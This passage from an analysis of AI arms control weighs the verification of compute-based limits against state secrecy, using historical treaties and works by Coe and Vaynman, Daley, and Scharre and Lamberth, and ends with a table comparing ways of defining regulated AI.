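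Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods of history. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that handled both his personal security and the concealment of weapons programmes. American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue, partly from captured recordings of his meetings, that he feared inspections would help the United States overthrow him, which it was trying to do.

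Between the world wars, the great powers could limit battleships because these took years to build and spies could watch the construction. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

Negotiators can sometimes ease the problem, as they did for the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. They later devised a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state has complied, though both sides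 would have to trust that inspector. In a 2026 book, Vaynman also argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to reach agreements.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the trade-off to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare all large training runs. The same cluster may serve companies, scientists and the armed forces, so logs that prove compliance could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips or which sites do secret work. Better AI makes detection easier, but it also lets a rival extract more secrets from the same logs. Daley proposes monitoring that discloses as little as possible beyond whether the state complied, and that lets the inspected state check what it has disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, which is still far from protecting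 a whole treaty against a hostile state.

Even good monitoring leaves some doubt, and governments have to decide how much they will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither figure came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. An AI agreement would involve similar bargaining over the smallest hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly they must detect it, since finding it after the developer has trained and copied the model would be too late to prevent anything.

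The trade-off between verification and secrecy is probably milder for definitions based on compute than for others. A count of operations needn't reveal how a model works. A capability test requires access to the model, and evidence of purpose may be in a government's plans and private messages.

### Conditions for successful arms control

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) draws several conditions for successful arms control from past agreements, and verification is only one of them. States must first want the limit, which depends on how they weigh the weapon's military value against the horror or instability it causes. The limit is then more likely to succeed if it draws a clear line, states can obey it and verify whether others do, and only a few countries have to agree. Military value matters most. Scharre and Lamberth derived these conditions from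 the same history they use them to explain, so the conditions work better as a checklist than as a way to predict success.

The ban on blinding lasers had weak verification, but it clearly defined a weapon that armies could do without. A compute ceiling would also be clear, and few countries can make the necessary chips. The main difficulty with a ceiling is that governments expect powerful AI to be extremely valuable, so they have more reason to cheat and will demand better proof that others aren't cheating.

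Developers must be able to obey a limit, and a compute limit is easier to obey than a capability limit. A developer might exceed a capability limit by accident, but it can obey a compute limit by stopping when its compute use reaches the ceiling. Accidental violations can undermine restraint, as happened after German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and the two countries' restraint about bombing cities soon collapsed.

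The table sets out what each kind of definition would require from an inspector.

| Definition | What someone observes | When | Who can observe it | Main way it errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Injuries, deaths or damage | After use | Doctors, investigators and courts | Acts too late or blames the wrong cause |
| Likely harm | Tests, incidents and data about users | Before or after release | Regulators, usually with the company's data | Relies on a forecast that may be wrong |
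| Purpose | Brochures, orders, designs and messages | From the design stage | Investigators with legal powers, spies and whistleblowers | Misses purposes that makers conceal |
| Training compute | Chips, power use and computing records | Before, during and after training | Developers and cloud companies; foreign inspectors with the state's consent | Misses hidden chips and efficient models, and covers harmless large ones |
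| Capability | Performance on chosen tasks | Once there is a model to test | Testers with access from the developer or by legal order | Misses abilities that the test doesn't bring out |
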